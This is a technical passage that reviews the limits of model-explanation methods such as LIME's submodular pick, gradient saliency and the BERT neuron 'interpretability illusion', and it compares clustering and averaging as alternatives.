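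Janušauskas (2019) took up the suggestion about colour in a Lithuanian-language master's thesis, *Vaizdų apdorojimui skirtų giliųjų neuroninių tinklų interpretavimas nuo modelio nepriklausomais metodais*. He explained the predictions of Inception v3, a widely used image network, for 200 random photographs. He kept the 1,275 patches with weights above 0.05 or below −0.05, sorted them by colour into 49 groups, and treated each group as one feature. Greedy selection covered all 49 groups with 26 photographs, and the first five photographs covered 21 groups.

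This makes feature coverage computable, but the result depends on the grouping. In a preliminary test, four standard clustering algorithms sorted the same 717 patches into 4, 12, 66 and 109 groups. Later, raising the cutoff for weights from 0.05 to 0.1 reduced the 49 groups to 7. For the same network, the same photographs can therefore have complete coverage under one setting and poor coverage under another.

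Colour is also a poor guide to content. White fur and snow could easily be grouped together, but someone inspecting the wolf and husky classifier needs to tell them apart. A red bus and a green bus would count as different features.

The thesis also shows that this kind of selection leaves out the photographs on which the network is least confident. Inception gave its top class an average probability of 0.70 on the 26 chosen photographs, compared with 0.58 on all 200. For the 18 photographs in which LIME found no patch with a weight beyond the cutoff, the average was only 0.25. An explanation without features adds no coverage, so the algorithm has no basis for selecting these photographs. Janušauskas suggests ranking all the photographs and looking at both ends of the list.

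Words can have the same problem as patches when their role depends on context. Madsen and colleagues point out that submodular pick handles text by treating each document as an unordered collection of words, so that each word has a fixed column in a table. But a network might have to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In the pair "How do I learn Spanish?" and "What is the best way to learn Spanish?", the word "Spanish" is evidence of a match, but it would be evidence against a match if the second question were about French. Submodular pick adds both uses together in one column, so after showing one it gives no credit for the other.

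One remedy, which appears to be untested, would be to give each word two columns, one for pairs in which both questions contain it and one for pairs in which only one does. A program can make that distinction automatically. But the columns still wouldn't capture the difference between "Does Google own YouTube?" and "Does YouTube own Google?", where both questions contain the same words in different roles.

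### Weights that change from run to run

LIME deletes words or patches at random, so its weights vary between runs. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because copies close to the original count for more, but later work has documented instability. Small errors in the weights can greatly change which explanations are selected, because the greedy algorithm picks the highest-scoring explanation even when the margin is tiny.

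The five-review example shows how this can happen. Suppose a second run of LIME raises both weights of "great" by 0.06 and moves both weights of "boring" 0.06 closer to zero. "Great" is now the more important word, with a column sum of 1.02 against 0.98. With a budget of two, the algorithm picks R2 and R3 instead of R4 and R1. The reader then draws the opposite conclusion about both "not" and "plot", even though the weights of those words haven't changed.

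Janušauskas ran LIME on 200 photographs, first with 100 altered copies of each and then with 500. Each time, submodular pick chose 100 of the photographs. The two selections shared 84 photographs.

The figure provides almost no evidence of stability. Once about 26 photographs have covered every colour group, the others add no coverage, and the program fills the remaining places in list order. Suppose that both runs needed 26 photographs, scattered at random through the list. Filling the other 74 places would bring in nearly all of the first 85 photographs both times. The two selections would then share about 87 photographs even if the 26 chosen for coverage in one run had no relation to the 26 in the other.

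Janušauskas also tried two scores that account for the size of the weights and keep giving credit for repeated features. With these, the selections shared 64 and 65 photographs. Two random selections of 100 would share 50 on average, or about 55 if both left out the 18 photographs without large weights. Changing the number of copies therefore changed the choice of photographs almost as much as drawing them at random would have.

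Other ways of dividing the photographs into patches might have given steadier results. Janušauskas compared six methods, and the one he used for selection was the most accurate with 500 copies, but its accuracy also fell fastest as the number of copies decreased. With any of these methods, going from 100 to 500 copies should cut the random error by slightly more than half, but each copy requires another run of the network.

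More copies do not help when the patches themselves are the problem. As Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, found with biological images, the parts of a picture that LIME marks as relevant vary strongly with the method used to divide it. The method that LIME normally uses agreed least with the areas that people had marked. (People may mark areas that the network ignores, so this doesn't prove that it was the least faithful.)

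*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in a picture can change the patches, and therefore the areas LIME highlights. It lets people draw the patches by hand, which reduces this instability but doesn't remove it. Drawing patches by hand is practical for a single scan, but not for the thousands of pictures that submodular pick has to explain before choosing any.

Explanations can also be wrong on purpose, since researchers have shown that they are easy to manipulate.

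### Faults the reader isn't looking for

The wolf and husky classifier relied on snow, which was easy to see and name. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal faults that nobody has thought of.

They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten dog breeds. To plant a fault, they added a signal to the training pictures of a single class, such as a hospital tag on every X-ray of a child before puberty. The other two signals were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to pictures from other classes switched its predictions to that class for more than 85% of them, and as sound if none of the three signals switched more than 10%.

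The explanations came from four methods based on gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it traces the output back through the network. Adebayo and colleagues compared each explanation with an ideal one that marked only the planted signal, using a standard measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

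The table gives the results for pictures that contained the tag.

| Method | Bone age, faulty | Bone age, sound | Knee, faulty | Knee, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

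The explanations marked the tag for both the faulty and the sound networks, often almost as clearly for the sound ones. With plain gradients on the dog pictures, the sound network's explanations resembled the ideal more closely than the faulty network's did. A marked tag is therefore not enough to conclude that the network relies on it. A better test, which Adebayo and colleagues used to identify the faulty networks, is to add or remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes, though someone must first suspect the tag.

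For the blurred background, no method scored above 0.35, even on a faulty network. LIME has a similar limitation. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". No set of patches can explain that label, because the tint covers the whole picture.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations of faulty and sound networks for pictures without the planted signal, since someone unaware of the signal might look only at such pictures. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, so the explanations differed. This is hard to interpret because two sound networks trained separately might differ just as much, and in any case an explanation can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture.

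They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants learned in advance about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a user-supplied concept, and a ranking of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. The table shows the median answers, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

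| Explanation | Sound, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had received no warning gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 3 with any kind of explanation and 4 without one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided person may still let a faulty model through. The median fell below 3 only among people who had both a warning and TCAV. TCAV suits people who have been warned because it tests a concept that someone has already named.

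Selecting explanations for coverage might have helped, but these experiments did not do so. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible signal to explain pictures that contain it, for the class associated with it. If only a few pictures contain the tag, coverage-based selection is more likely than random selection to include one of them, provided that the tag has its own column.

That condition often fails for images. Adebayo and colleagues found that standard algorithms for dividing pictures into patches isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not help with the stripes or the blur. If one picture in ten had the tag, only 2.5% of all pictures would have a patch containing the tag alone, and six randomly chosen explanations would have a 14% chance of including one of those pictures. Submodular pick could improve on that chance if it matched the tags across pictures,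 but a reader would still have to find the tag suspicious.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this pessimism. It proposes a different measure for comparing explanations of any kind, and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. But even if a measure can distinguish the explanations of faulty networks from those of sound ones, someone inspecting a single network has no sound version to compare it with.

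### Patterns that belong to one dataset

Examples can also suggest a convincing pattern that disappears in different data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in the final layer of BERT, which represents a sentence as 768 numbers, called neurons. To find out whether each neuron stands for something people can name, they ran 624,712 sentences through the network and read the ten that produced the highest value for a given neuron.

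The sentences came from four datasets. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Its top sentences from online novels described characters taking something out of a pocket or bag. Each set of examples looked consistent, so someone who had searched only one dataset would have had little reason to doubt their interpretation of the neuron.

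Neuron 221 was not unusual. For a random sample of neurons, two people independently found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences, compared with 14% of sets of sentences drawn at random. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Arbitrary mixtures of neurons produced patterns just as often as single neurons did, so finding a pattern isn't evidence that a neuron has a special role.

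Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion:

- Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so the highest values in each come from different kinds of sentence.
- BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten that score highest on almost any measure tend to resemble each other.
- People differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

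Unusual sentences also contributed. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of the top places, but removing them did not eliminate the illusion.

They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which can eliminate most apparent patterns. They looked for words that became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, as a neuron's value rose. Within one dataset, between 23% and 30% of the combinations of word and neuron showed such a trend. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets, about one in fourteen of those found in a single dataset. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some patterns in BERT do hold widely, but they can't be identified from the ten top sentences alone.

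Submodular pick has the same dependence on the data, even though it doesn't look for extreme examples, because it computes each feature's importance from a sum over one dataset. If someone had explained the newsgroup classifier's predictions for ordinary web pages about religion, "Posting" would probably have had little importance. Feature coverage would have been just as high, but a reader might have approved a classifier that still depended on "Posting".

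Researchers still label parts of language models based on the texts that activate them most, often using a second language model to write the labels. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its labels may escape the illusion because it studies only neurons that promote one particular next word, which should behave more consistently, and because it draws its examples from a collection of many smaller datasets. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values only in one kind of text. Gao and colleagues' 2026 rules carry a related risk, since a classifier's internal variable for "amazing" was active in a negative review. In both cases, a label is safer if it also predicts the neuron's or variable's activity in new texts, including those that activate it only weakly.

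### Using every explanation

Submodular pick has to explain the whole dataset, so a researcher could summarise all the explanations instead of showing a few. For example, clustering them would show a reader the groups of similar explanations and the size of each group. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered explanations in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), which Adebayo and colleagues cite as one demonstration that explanations can reveal spurious features.

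Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, cluster a different kind of explanation. For each input, they look for a small set of features that is enough for the model to reach the same decision when average values replace all the others. The algorithm removes features one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the output least. It then builds the set from the last features removed, sets those features aside, and repeats the search until the remaining features no longer support the decision. For a 100-word review, the first search takes about 5,000 runs of the network, as many as LIME uses for one explanation at its default setting.

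Carter and colleagues applied this method to two neural networks that predicted whether beer reviews were positive about aroma. One was a convolutional network, which responds to short runs of words, and the other was an LSTM, which reads the words in order. Some clusters contained plausible clues, such as "grapefruit", "mango" and "pineapple". But clusters such as "delicious" and "very nice" came entirely from the convolutional network. Carter and colleagues concluded that this network was worse at distinguishing praise for a beer's aroma from praise for its taste or look. A few explanations of the convolutional network alone might have included "delicious" without showing that the LSTM did not depend on it.

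Clustering partly avoids the problem of mismatched features, because it needs only a distance between explanations, not shared columns. Carter and colleagues compared reviews by the words their sets had in common, and handwritten digits by pixel position. Position works for digits because they are centered and similar in size. It would work much worse for photographs, where a dog can appear anywhere in the image.

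The size of a cluster also shows how common a pattern is, which coverage-based selection hides by giving no credit for repetition. Because each set contains features that are sufficient together, "not" and "bad" can appear as a pair. However, Carter and colleagues' algorithm returns no explanation for any input that gets the same decision as an input made up entirely of average values.

A spurious feature may be easier to notice in a cluster of a hundred pictures with the same tag than in one patch of one picture. But clustering doesn't identify the tag as a fault, and an algorithm that sets outliers aside may discard a rare spurious feature. The clusters also depend on the distance measure and algorithm chosen, as the range from 4 to 109 groups of image patches shows.

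*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) leaves some of these choices to the user by providing an interactive display of clustered explanations. Its evaluation suggests that the display encouraged people to come up with more ideas about a model. Having more ideas is useful for finding faults, but the ideas may not be accurate.

The other way to use every explanation is to average the weights of each feature. Madsen and colleagues mention combining word weights as future research for text, and many tools already average weights for tabular data. Averaging deals better with unstable weights. If the errors in different explanations are independent, averaging 2,210 explanations reduces the random error to about a forty-seventh of the error in one. The result also doesn't depend on the order in which a greedy algorithm selects explanations.

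Averaging explanations doesn't remove errors that have the same sign in every explanation. SHAP's positive weights for stop words reflect grammar, and averaging more sentences would only make them look more certain. An average also hides cases where a feature's weight changes sign between inputs. Like submodular pick, averaging requires features that match across inputs, so it can't be done for image patches until someone has grouped them.

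Averaging is worst at revealing rare faults. Suppose a tag has a weight of 0.5 in 1% of inputs, while a harmless feature has a weight of 0.02 in half of them. The tag averages 0.005 and the harmless feature 0.01, so the tag ranks lower although it can decide a prediction by itself. Feature coverage also gives the tag less importance, but it counts each feature only once, so a reader who inspects enough explanations will eventually see the tag.

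Clustering and averaging cannot reveal the network's reliance on a feature that is missing from the dataset. If no picture in the collection contains the hospital tag, the tag will not appear in any cluster and its average weight will be zero, even if adding the tag to a picture would change the network's prediction.
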